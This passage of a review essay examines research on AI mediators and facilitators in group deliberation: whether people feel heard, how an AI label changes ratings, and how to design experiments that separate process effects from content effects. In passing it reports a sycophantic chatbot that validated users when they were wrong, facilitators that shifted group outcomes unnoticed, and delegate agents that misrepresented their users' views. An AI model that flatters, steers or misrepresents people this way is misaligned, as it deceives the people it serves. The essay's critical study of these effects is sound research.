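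A few participants did have suspicions. One wondered in an interview whether the vote percentages were real, but decided that at least the profiles were genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. Both the suspicion and the conclusion were correct. Because every recording on the display came from a real person, the misleading selection of recordings was more convincing.

The effect on trust is real despite the staging. Someone who loses a real vote would also see that most of the crowd disagreed with her, and an honest display might reassure her just as well. But an organiser who chooses which voices members hear could not use their trust as evidence that the choice was fair.

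### AI help for an outnumbered junior

Fulay and colleagues' participants never spoke to the people who outvoted them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had to argue with a majority that had power over them. The researchers placed 96 South Koreans in 24 groups of four, each with three seniors and one junior chosen at random. The groups discussed two invented business decisions by text: whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus, though in the end the researchers paid everyone the same.

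Each group made one decision without AI and another with one of two kinds of AI help. In half the groups, an AI agent posted a counterargument after every eight messages. It summarised the view that was gaining ground, expressed some agreement with it and then asked a question that might make the group reconsider. The agent worked on its own, and the junior had no special access to it.

In the other groups, the junior could also send private messages to the agent, which reworded them and posted them as its own opinions. The agent still posted counterarguments when it had no private message to pass on, so that the seniors could not tell which posts came from the junior. Only the junior knew about the private channel. The researchers expected the channel to make dissent safer because it hid who disagreed and that any human disagreed at all.

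The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Own influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Comfort in expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

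In Lee and Lee's (2026) *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, juniors were happiest when the AI argued by itself and unhappiest when it gave them an extra way to be heard. The seniors' ratings changed little. Yet Lee and Lee report that the seniors' preference prevailed in about 80 per cent of decisions across all conditions, and they conclude that neither kind of help was enough to shift the outcomes.

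In exit interviews, several seniors said they had paid little attention to the agent. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one explained. Ignoring the agent's own counterarguments did the junior no harm, and the agent had still shown that disagreement was possible. One junior said that because of the agent's dissent, "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". But when the agent relayed a junior's message, seniors who ignored it were ignoring the junior, and only the junior knew it. One junior had expected the agent's backing to win the idea more recognition, and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. This is not pseudo-voice in the strict sense, because the seniors had not asked for the junior's view and did not know they were receiving it.

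The private channel also had practical drawbacks. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the agent and then wait up to eight messages for it to speak, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One complained that the agent had made an idea sound too formal, and others were unsure who would be responsible if a reworded message changed the decision. Some of their dissatisfaction may therefore have come from using an awkward tool rather than from being ignored. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people edit and approve the agent's wording and choose when it appears, which would help separate these two explanations.

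The researchers also report that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors with the relay typed 709 characters on average, compared with 578 without AI, but this increase was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The number of messages they sent was about the same.

The juniors' ratings varied with the kind of help they received. If the decisions did not vary too, this would be strong evidence that process matters apart from outcome. But we cannot tell whether they did, because the figure of 80 per cent is an average over 48 decisions and the researchers do not give it separately for each kind of help. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the seniors prevailed in 19 of the 24 discussions without AI, 8 of the 12 with counterarguments and 11 of the 12 with relayed messages. The total would still be 38 of 48, or 79 per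 cent, but the juniors would have got their way most often in the discussions with counterarguments, where they were most satisfied. So few decisions could hardly explain the whole pattern in the ratings, but they could explain part of it.

The samples are also small, with only 12 juniors experiencing each kind of help. Their ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of nearly two points. The gap of 1.83 points in satisfaction with the decision has a standard error of about 0.77, calculated from the raw averages. The direction is probably right, but the size could be very different in another sample. Culture may matter too, since Lee and colleagues note that respect for hierarchy is relatively strong in South Korea.

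An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine also rewords what members tell it in private, but all members know this and have to read and rate the result. The seniors could skip a relayed message because they thought nobody in the group stood behind it. But if Ruth's opponents read her point about tax in a group statement, they know that one of the five probably made it.

### Facilitators in a live discussion

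A facilitator guides a discussion as it happens, for example by summarising what people have said or inviting quiet members to speak. Two large experiments with AI facilitators recorded both how people felt about the discussion and what the group decided.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three people to divide money between charities over three rounds. In each round, members privately proposed a split between three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and then proposed a final split. The money was real, $7,200 in total, and a group's proposals carried more weight the more closely its members agreed. In the larger of the two studies, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that asked questions when it noticed common failures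 of discussion, such as agreement without reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely anyway. After each round, members rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. They rated feeling heard and understood at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. But when asked at the end which round they preferred, they chose the facilitated rounds disproportionately often. The most common reason they gave was that the facilitator had included everyone.

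Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, because the facilitators did not make participation more equal. They measured inequality as the variance in how many messages the three members sent. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with summaries and 2.14 with questions, while the members' own messages fell from 15 to 14 per round. "Illusion" may be too strong. A member who speaks once and finds her point in the summary has a reason to feel included, and message counts would not detect this. But if the facilitators had improved most people's experience in this way, ratings of feeling heard should have risen, unless they were already too high to show it.

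The smaller study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators and also found that ratings and preferences can differ. Members felt heard slightly more with Claude 4.5 Haiku (4.3) than with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 mini (both 4.1). Haiku spoke least and left the most room for human messages. But members preferred it least and rated it much lower for making the discussion productive. People may choose a facilitator that visibly helps, even if they feel no more heard with it.

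In the larger study, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the money with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result holds after correcting for tests of nine charities and two facilitators. They suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. If one member suggests giving a charity only 10 per cent and the facilitator repeats that figure in its summary, the others may start to bargain from it.

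Here the results changed, but the ratings did not reflect it. Members could not notice the shift, because each group saw only its own discussion and the shift appears only when hundreds of discussions are compared. Parisi and colleagues add that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome. However, their questionnaires included no question about trust, and the closest ratings barely differed between conditions, so the claim seems to rest on people's preference for facilitated rounds.

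Unlike the charity task, the task in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) had a best answer, so researchers could judge a group's decision without relying on its members' opinion of it. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, and each member received only some of the facts. With one point for every favourable fact and minus one for every unfavourable one, the cities scored 6, 2 and 0. But the researchers had divided the facts so that the city with 2 points looked best to every member. A group could discover the best city only by pooling what its members knew.

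Each of the 281 groups had either no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator without special training, or an AI facilitator based on GPT-4o. The AI posted at least every 90 seconds and often addressed quiet members by name. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with the AI and 39 per cent of the groups without a facilitator.

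Groups with the AI chose the best city 23 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. Members' ratings of how much they had contributed, how much they had influenced the decision and how productive the discussion had been did not differ between conditions. Their confidence in the result also did not reflect its quality. In all four conditions members rated their success highly, although at least two-thirds of the groups in each had missed the best city.

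The decisions probably stayed the same because the additional facts seldom changed which city the facts supported overall. If groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63 per cent of those with the AI and 60 per cent of those without a facilitator would have chosen the best city. Instead, they seem to have given too much weight to facts about the city every member had favoured at the start.

The flat ratings may have a more mundane explanation. The share of groups in which everyone contributed rose by 22 percentage points. Suppose that in each of those additional groups, one quiet member felt a full point better about her contribution. Her group's average would rise by a fifth of a point, and the average over all groups would rise by about 0.04, too little for a study of this size to detect. A facilitator that helps only a few quiet members can therefore seem to have no effect on how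 people feel, so an organiser who wants to know whether a process includes quiet or outnumbered members needs to look at their ratings separately, as Lee and colleagues did with the juniors.

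## Whether people feel heard when the listener is an AI

In the classic experiments, a human asked people for their views, and the relational account of voice depends on this. An experimenter or judge who asks for Ruth's opinion confirms her standing in the group because he belongs to it or speaks for it. An AI mediator neither belongs to the group nor speaks for it. If voice works only when the invitation comes from someone whose regard Ruth values, then an AI's invitation to write a paragraph may add little to her endorsement of the group statement, and the statement's content would have to explain most of that endorsement.

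### The reply and the label

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of what an AI writes from the effect of what people think of AI. The researchers asked 540 people, most of them in the United States, to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Either another participant or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, then wrote a reply meant to make the person feel understood. The researchers kept the replies similar in length. They labelled each reply as coming from a human or from Bing Chat, and some of the labels were false. The 456 people who finished the study rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

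*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reanalyzes the study's open data and reports the differences in points on seven-point scales.

| | Reply written by AI rather than a human | Label naming AI rather than a human |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Belief that the responder understood | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

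The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but labeling a reply as AI-written offset that advantage. The label reduced how heard people felt by about the same amount whether an AI or a human had written the reply, so the two effects can be added. When both labels were true, people felt about as heard by the AI as by the human (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.20). *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* interprets this as a sign that people can benefit from an AI's reply even when they know an AI wrote it.

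The AI label lowered ratings of connection the most and ratings of accuracy the least. When Ruth decides whether a group statement captures her view, she is judging something closer to accuracy than to connection. Knowing that an AI wrote the statement may therefore reduce her endorsement less than it reduces her sense of being heard.

Bing Chat is out of date, but later studies with other models have found the same label effect. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label changed. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The effect held for longer and shorter replies and for several language models, and it came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

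In *Replication of Study 1a* (2025), Zhao, a Stanford student, repeated the first of these studies with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 272 participants rated the empathy of the same kind of reply at an average of 9.15 out of 10 when it was labeled as human and 8.46 when it was labeled as AI. This gap of 0.47 standard deviations is somewhat larger than the original 0.34. For one part of empathy, understanding what someone feels, the gap was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.078). It was clearer for sharing the feeling and for wanting to help. An AI mediator's job is mostly to understand, so these studies may overstate how much less heard people feel when they know the mediator is an AI.

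Putting a human in charge of the AI may not make people rate its responses as highly as a human's. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment that labeled medical advice as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Readers rated the advice as less empathic and less reliable under the AI label than under the human label, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, and they rated it no higher under the joint label. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

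*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, is more favourable to AI. Participants felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15). This 1.28-point difference is nearly twice as large as the drop caused by the AI label in Yin and colleagues' study. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the best current AI replies may make people feel more heard than human replies do, even when people know an AI wrote them.

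Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found an advantage in the AI label itself. Across six studies with 3,341 participants in total, people who received support after a rude remark or a social slight worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so it exceeded their expectations more than a human did, and they therefore thought its support more effective. The first result fits the relational account, since a listener whose regard can raise Ruth's standing can also think less of her. A machine can do neither, so she may write a franker paragraph for it. The second result depends on low expectations of AI, which may rise.

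People also seem to want a human listener for reasons that ratings of a reply do not capture. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding in its title, and Rubin and colleagues' participants also chose human empathy when they wanted emotional engagement.

Except for the experiment on medical advice, these studies concern comfort after a personal difficulty, and none involved accepting or rejecting a group's decision. They show that an AI can make people feel heard, which is the first half of the process explanation. They do not test the second half, which is that people who feel heard by an AI accept an outcome more readily.

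### What a label changes

Some experiments have measured both people's opinion of an AI and its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same chatbot, which tended to agree with whatever they said. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that such chatbots had harmed people's relationships. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for persuasive messages. Someone could therefore think less of a mediator they know is an AI and still find its text just as convincing.

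People sometimes object to something other than the AI label. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that joined discussions and led participants to express a wider range of arguments. The researchers had expected participants to find these discussions more representative. When the bot acted as moderator, participants found them less representative, by 0.19 points whether or not a label identified it as an AI. Perhaps they noticed someone steering the conversation and disliked it, whether that was a person or an AI.

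### The AI penalty before anyone takes part

People in these experiments had already agreed to take part and had seen what the AI could do, but someone deciding whether to accept an invitation to an AI-mediated deliberation has only a description of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the adult population. Each person read six short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from a list of twelve. Three of the six, chosen at random, gave the task to "AI tools" and the other three to "human moderators".

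After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a session and rated its likely quality on five statements, including "I trust this process" and one about whether people like them would find it difficult to get their voices heard. When AI did the task, interest fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale and expected quality by 0.29. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is precisely estimated but modest, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality.

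The penalty varied with the task. In an exploratory comparison, respondents objected to AI that summarised contributions, highlighted or structured arguments, or aggregated opinions, which is most of what an AI mediator does. They did not object to AI fact-checking, although language models are arguably less suited to that than to the other tasks.

It also varied with people's attitudes to AI, while their attitudes to technology in general made no difference. With each attitude measured in points above or below the average, the model's estimate for willingness to take part is

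effect of AI = −0.30 + 0.07 × benefits − 0.13 × risks + 0.03 × experience + 0.10 × human-likeness.

"Benefits" and "risks" are the benefits and risks a person expects AI to bring to society, and "experience" is how often they use it. "Human-likeness" is how far they believe an AI could have a personality, a sense of humour, morals or consciousness. Someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all four would prefer the AI session by about 0.17 points, while someone equally unfavourable would prefer the human session by about 0.77 points.

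The last term fits the idea that being heard needs a listener with a mind, since people who could imagine an AI having a mind were less bothered by an AI listener. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who like AI for other reasons may also be more willing to believe it has a personality.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say their result contradicts the high satisfaction in the Habermas Machine experiments, and suggest that experience of AI mediation may win people over. Both results can be true, because the survey measured what people expect, while Tessler and colleagues measured what participants thought afterwards. But organisers must first persuade people to take part despite their expectations. If people wary of AI stay away, ordinary checks on age, income and education would not reveal their absence.

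### Dividing goods by algorithm

Unlike offering comfort or writing summaries, dividing goods creates winners and losers. In 2017 the computer scientists Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal studied groups that used algorithms with mathematically proven fairness properties to divide things among their members. In interviews, about a third of participants thought the algorithm's division was less than fair. Some had a different idea of fairness from the algorithm's, some wanted to be generous to a friend, and some struggled to turn their preferences into numbers.

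In a second study, people thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair than decisions their group had reached by discussion. The size of the difference depended on their power within the group and their knowledge of programming. Discussion gives members both voice and decision control, so the comparison does not show whether people objected to the machine itself or to losing the chance to bargain.

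Lee and colleagues tested some of these factors separately in 2019. They explained the algorithm's standard of fairness to groups, then showed how each person's inputs had led to the division, and finally let the group adjust the result. Explaining the standard did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how inputs led to the division had mixed effects, because some people discovered that they had done worse than others. The division consistently seemed fairer when the group could change it, partly because members who tried to improve on it found out how hard that was.

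For an AI mediator, this suggests that explaining the Schulze method to Ruth would help less than letting her group edit the final text. It also complicates the process explanation, because control over the outcome was the element that reliably helped, and a group that redistributes goods changes the content of the decision as well as how it was made.

### Whether being heard needs someone to hear

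These results describe what people feel, but a person can feel heard even when nobody has listened. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Stanford political theorist Lowry Pressly asks what citizens may lose and gain when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation.

When the listener is an AI, people may lose someone who can answer for what happens next. Suppose a council officer reads Ruth's paragraph and leaves out her argument about tax. She can ask him why, and he owes her a reason. If the reason is poor, he may be ashamed of it, and his employer or the voters can hold it against him. A language model can generate an explanation when she asks, but nobody can hold the model to it. On this view, hearing someone means taking on an obligation to her, so a system that cannot have obligations can only process what she wrote.

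Research on ordinary listening gives this view some support. Employees interviewed for *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work* said that attentive behaviour was usually not enough. They felt heard when the listener made a reasonable attempt to meet their need, sometimes over weeks, and unheard when the listener paid attention but then did nothing. *Feeling heard: Operationalizing a key concept for social relations* found that people felt more heard in conversations between equals than in those where the other person had more authority. An AI mediator is not Ruth's equal in any usual sense, and it cannot come back next week to tell her what the council did. But both studies are about human listeners, and an organiser could provide the follow-up.

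The opposing view is that a person has been heard as long as what she said reaches the decision intact and gets the weight it should. A voter needs the counting machine to count her ballot correctly, not to understand her, and she would rightly prefer an accurate machine to a sympathetic official who loses ballots. On this view, the mediator passes on what Ruth said to the other four members, and they are the ones who hear her, when they read the group statement.

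A 2024 deliberation in Taiwan on fraudulent online advertisements fits this picture. Small groups of citizens discussed proposals with one another while AI transcribed and synthesised what they said. An article in the online magazine The Renovator reports that people felt heard and that their proposals became law. The article is an advocate's account, and the citizens also had human listeners and a government prepared to act, so it shows at most that people can still feel heard when AI works in the background.

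The comparison with a counting machine works less well for a system that writes. A ballot has one correct reading, but a mediator has to decide which of Ruth's points matter, and five members' paragraphs can support many different statements. Someone has to be responsible for those choices, but it does not have to be the AI. An organiser can take responsibility by publishing how the system works, correcting its omissions and telling members what came of the statement, much as a court is responsible for its interpreters. The instrumental value of voice requires only that the system take up Ruth's argument accurately, since her chances of a better outcome depend only on that. The non-instrumental value requires people who take responsibility for the system, and it would be lost if they blamed the AI whenever a member complained.

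### Representatives that deliberate for absent people

Most AI mediators still require members to write, read and rate. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform, *HABERMOLT*, on which an AI agent does this on the user's behalf. The agent interviews the user and keeps a written record of her views. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals she has chosen, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her, writes an opinion in her name and ranks the candidate statements. Agents can also write their own statements. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner and recalculates the result whenever an agent or a user changes something.

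The user may not know that any of this has happened. Once a week she receives an email about the recent action by her agent that another language model rated most likely to misrepresent her. She can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written. In Avery's experiment, having the opportunity to speak affected perceived fairness, but speaking did not. This is some reason to think that being able to correct the agent could preserve part of the value of voice. However, people in Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves, which is a reason to doubt it.

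The platform's data suggest that uptake is a problem too. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same few words. Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The opinions were probably similar because a language model fills gaps in what it knows about a user with its own usual view of the topic. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may already have had more distinctive views.

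Low and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent represents a person if it leads to the same collective outcome that the person would have reached by taking part herself. This makes accurate uptake testable, but it protects minorities poorly. Suppose three members of a group of five are certain to keep the voting age at 18, and Ruth disagrees. An agent that argued for 18 on her behalf would still pass the test, because the outcome would be the same. A fair process is supposed to matter most to the people who lose, yet their agents could misstate their views and still meet this standard.

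Delegation also changes what endorsement means. On HABERMOLT, the agents' rankings determine the winning statement, so a statement can win before any of the people it represents have read it. Its score is then only a prediction of whether they would accept it, and includes no effect of feeling heard.

### Endorsement in tests and in open use

Developers often test texts without saying who wrote them, to keep prejudice about AI out of the ratings. But participants in a real deliberation will know something about the source, so these ratings can overstate or understate how well they will respond to the text.

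The test may overestimate endorsement. Readers who assume that a person wrote the statement may credit it with understanding and care, but would withdraw that credit if they learned that an AI wrote it. Recruitment can add to the error even when the statement is correctly labelled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser invites 50 people who are comfortable with AI and 50 who are wary of it, and that 40 of the first group and 20 of the second accept. If 80 per cent of the comfortable group and 50 per cent of the wary group would endorse the statement, endorsement is 70 per cent among those who come, compared with 65 per cent if everyone had come.

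Endorsement may also be too low. People who know they are writing to a machine may be franker about what they want, giving the mediator better material, and may be pleasantly surprised by a statement that would earn a human writer little credit. People also form beliefs about the source when there is no label. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI help behind a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic, though Zhao's smaller replication could not confirm this. As more people assume that AI wrote whatever they read, they will increasingly rate unlabelled statements lower too, without the benefit that comes from disclosing the source.

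## What an endorsement score can separate, and a design that would do it

Even when members know who or what wrote a group statement, their endorsement is a single number that several things can raise. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic debate, calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined" for this reason. Members would give high ratings if they had reasoned their way to common ground, but also if they had merely received wording that everyone found acceptable. The rating likewise can't distinguish the effects of process and content, but an experiment can if it varies the two separately.

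### Two switches and four cells

Suppose that Ruth's endorsement depends on whether she took part, meaning that she submitted a paragraph and believed the AI mediator would use it, and on whether the mediator drafted the statement from her view. Let E(t, v) be the average endorsement among people like Ruth, where t is 1 if they took part and 0 if not, and v is 1 if the mediator drafted the statement from their view and 0 if not. The averages in this table are invented and use a seven-point scale.

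| | Text draws only on other people's views | Text draws on her view |
|---|---|---|
| Did not take part | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Took part | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The process effect is what taking part adds when the text owes nothing to her:

E(1, 0) − E(0, 0) = 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6

The content effect is what a text drawn from her view adds when she did not take part:

E(0, 1) − E(0, 0) = 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5

The interaction is what the combination adds beyond the sum of those two effects:

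E(1, 1) − E(1, 0) − E(0, 1) + E(0, 0) = 5.4 − 4.6 − 4.5 + 4.0 = 0.3

In this example, the mediator's text alone accounts for only 0.5 points of the 5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4 point gap between members rating their own group's statement and outsiders rating a statement written for other people. A developer who compared only these two ratings might credit the whole gap to the text.

The interaction belongs to neither process nor content alone. People who have written something may enjoy finding it in the statement. Or they may feel ignored when they can't find it, which would lower the 4.6. Researchers should report the interaction separately, because some common methods hide it. For example, averaging each effect over both settings of the other switch gives 0.75 for process and 0.65 for content, and each figure includes half of the interaction.

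Google DeepMind's two exclusion tests compared texts only among people who had taken part. In the example, the difference in such a test would be 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8, which is the content effect plus the interaction. The difference would be smaller for an outsider who shares Ruth's view, so even a well-run exclusion test could overstate how much a statement will appeal to people outside the group.

### Filling the two hard cells

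Members who rate their own group's statement have both taken part in the process and supplied material for the text, while outsiders who rate a statement written for other people have done neither. The other two cells of the design, where raters have done only one of these, are harder to create because people who take part normally also supply the material.

To test the effect of participation alone, researchers can run the whole session and then show members a statement that the system drafted for another group on the same question. If everyone thinks alike, as whole groups often did in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, that statement may suit Ruth as well as her own group's. The researchers would therefore need questions that divide people. They should also draw the other group's statement at random. If they picked one that Ruth was bound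 to dislike, they would be measuring how much she minds losing rather than whether a text made for her suits her better.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes close to filling this cell on a large scale. Its researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people in the United States then each wrote an opinion and rated a summary drawn entirely from other people's opinions. However, these raters had no reason to think that what they wrote would shape the summaries, so they did not take part in the sense that matters here. Comparing them with people who expect the mediator to use what they write would separate the effect of writing from the effect of believing that the writing counts.

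To test the effect of content alone, researchers need Ruth's view without her participation. They could take it from a survey she answered weeks earlier for another purpose, with the voting age as one question among many. The platform built by Low and colleagues does something similar when an agent writes an opinion from its stored record of an absent user. But these users are still somewhat involved, since they gave the agent that record so that it could speak for them. The agents' opinions were also much alike, which suggests that general information about a person may not produce a text that fits her view on a particular question.

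Ruth's view should also be collected in the same way for both cells whose texts draw on it. If participants write a careful paragraph while outsiders give a hurried survey answer, the texts will fit participants better, and researchers will mistake that for an effect of taking part. One remedy is to survey everyone before assigning them at random. People assigned to take part would see their survey paragraph again and submit it unchanged to the mediator. The others would hear about the mediator only when they rated a text. This is minimal participation, so the design would probably underestimate the effect of a full session, but it would avoid the uneven recruitment that weakened the interview results of Fulay and colleagues.

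### The number of people needed

Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each cell to detect a difference d between two averages is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. If s is 1.5, the process effect of 0.6 needs about 98 people per cell and the content effect of 0.5 needs about 141.

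Detecting the interaction takes many more people. It combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so the 2 at the start of the formula becomes a 4. The invented interaction of 0.3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, is also half the size of the process effect, and halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed. The design therefore needs about 784 people per cell, or 3,136 in all. Judging by the published intervals, Fulay and colleagues' four-group experiment could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

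These figures are correct only if ratings are independent, but members of a group read the same statement, so their ratings may be correlated. If researchers assign whole groups of m people to a cell, they have to multiply the figures by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the ratings of two members of the same group. With five members and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so 98 becomes about 137 and 784 becomes about 1,098.

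Groups can also lose members partway through an experiment. Parisi and colleagues planned their charity experiments with the group as the unit, and recruited enough people for 86 groups in one study and 265 in the other. They had to discard a whole group whenever one member left during a round, and finished with 68 and 225 groups.

A design that needs fewer people has each person rate two statements, one drawn from her own view and one from other people's. Comparing each person's two ratings removes the differences between generous and harsh raters. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, detecting the interaction takes about 784 people in total instead of 3,136, though neither figure allows for grouping. The drawback is that each person sees the two texts side by side and may guess which one is supposed to be hers.

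### Three versions of one statement

A statement drawn from Ruth's view may acknowledge it, accommodate it or do both, so comparing the four cells still doesn't separate these two parts of the content effect. Researchers can separate them by writing three versions of the same statement and showing each person one at random.

The silent version would recommend keeping the voting age at 18 for every election and leave out Ruth's argument. The second version would make the same recommendation but add that some members think young people who work and pay tax deserve a vote. The third would recommend a trial of voting at 16 in local elections, also without mentioning Ruth's argument. The difference in ratings between the silent version and the second is the effect of acknowledgement, and the difference between the silent version and the third is the effect of accommodation. All three should be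 about the same length, because length alone can affect ratings.

Running this test on both participants and non-participants would also show why acknowledgement works, if it does. A mention may please anyone who shares Ruth's opinion because it treats the opinion as respectable, or it may please only Ruth because it shows that somebody read her paragraph. The following averages, also invented, are for supporters of voting at 16.

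| | Silent | Mentions the view | Changes the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Did not take part | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Here the trial raises endorsement by 1.1 points for everyone. The mention raises it by 0.8 points among people who took part but only 0.2 among those who did not, so most of its effect on participants comes from the process. An organiser who surveyed only participants would conclude that the mention works nearly as well as the trial, and would then be surprised by its weaker effect on the wider public. Researchers would need about 196 people per cell, or 1,176 in all, to detect the 0.6-point difference between participants and non-participants.

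Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers should ask everyone what the statement commits the group to, because a hurried reader may mistake a kind mention for a concession. They should also collect ratings from the opponents of voting at 16, who probably lose little from a mention but may lose a lot from a trial. Without those ratings, researchers can't tell whether a developer who maximises average endorsement would have any reason to offer the trial.

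### Why asking people whether they felt heard does not settle it

A questionnaire is much cheaper than any of these designs. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which people rated discussions run by an AI moderator about as highly as discussions run by humans, on questions such as whether "opposing arguments were considered". Researchers could add a question about feeling heard and calculate how much of the effect of taking part the answers account for.

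Statisticians call this calculation mediation analysis. The name has nothing to do with settling disputes, and refers to an intermediate variable that carries the effect of a cause to an outcome. In Ruth's case, the cause is taking part, the intermediate variable is feeling heard and the outcome is endorsement. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the effect that passes through the intermediate variable in a way that shows why it is hard to measure. Let H(1) be how heard Ruth would feel if she took part and H(0) how heard she would feel if she did not. Let Y(t, h) be her endorsement given her participation t and her feeling h. For someone who takes part, the effect that passes through feeling heard is

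Y(1, H(1)) − Y(1, H(0)).

The second term is her endorsement if she took part but felt only as heard as she would have without taking part. No experiment can observe this for anyone, so researchers have to infer it from other people by assuming sequential ignorability. This assumption requires, first, that taking part is as good as random, which researchers can guarantee by assigning it at random. Second, among people with the same assignment and the same measured background, feeling heard must also be as good as random. Researchers do not assign how heard people feel, and Imai and colleagues emphasise that nobody can test this second part directly, even in a randomised experiment.

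Their example is a study in which 136 students watched one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a question of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report made students care more about public order and seemed to make them less tolerant of the rally, though this second effect was uncertain. The link between concern for order and intolerance could reflect students' politics, rather than the concern causing the intolerance. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also felt differently about the Klan whichever report they saw.

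Ratings of feeling heard have the same weakness. A cheerful or polite person may give high marks to everything, including how heard she felt and how much she agrees. Suppose, as an invented example, that taking part raises feeling heard by 0.8 points and endorsement by 0.6, but feeling heard has no effect on endorsement. Suppose also that cheerfulness raises both ratings and accounts for half of the remaining variation in each. In a standard mediation analysis, each extra point of feeling heard would go with half a point of endorsement, so 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise would appear to pass through feeling heard, when the true figure is zero.

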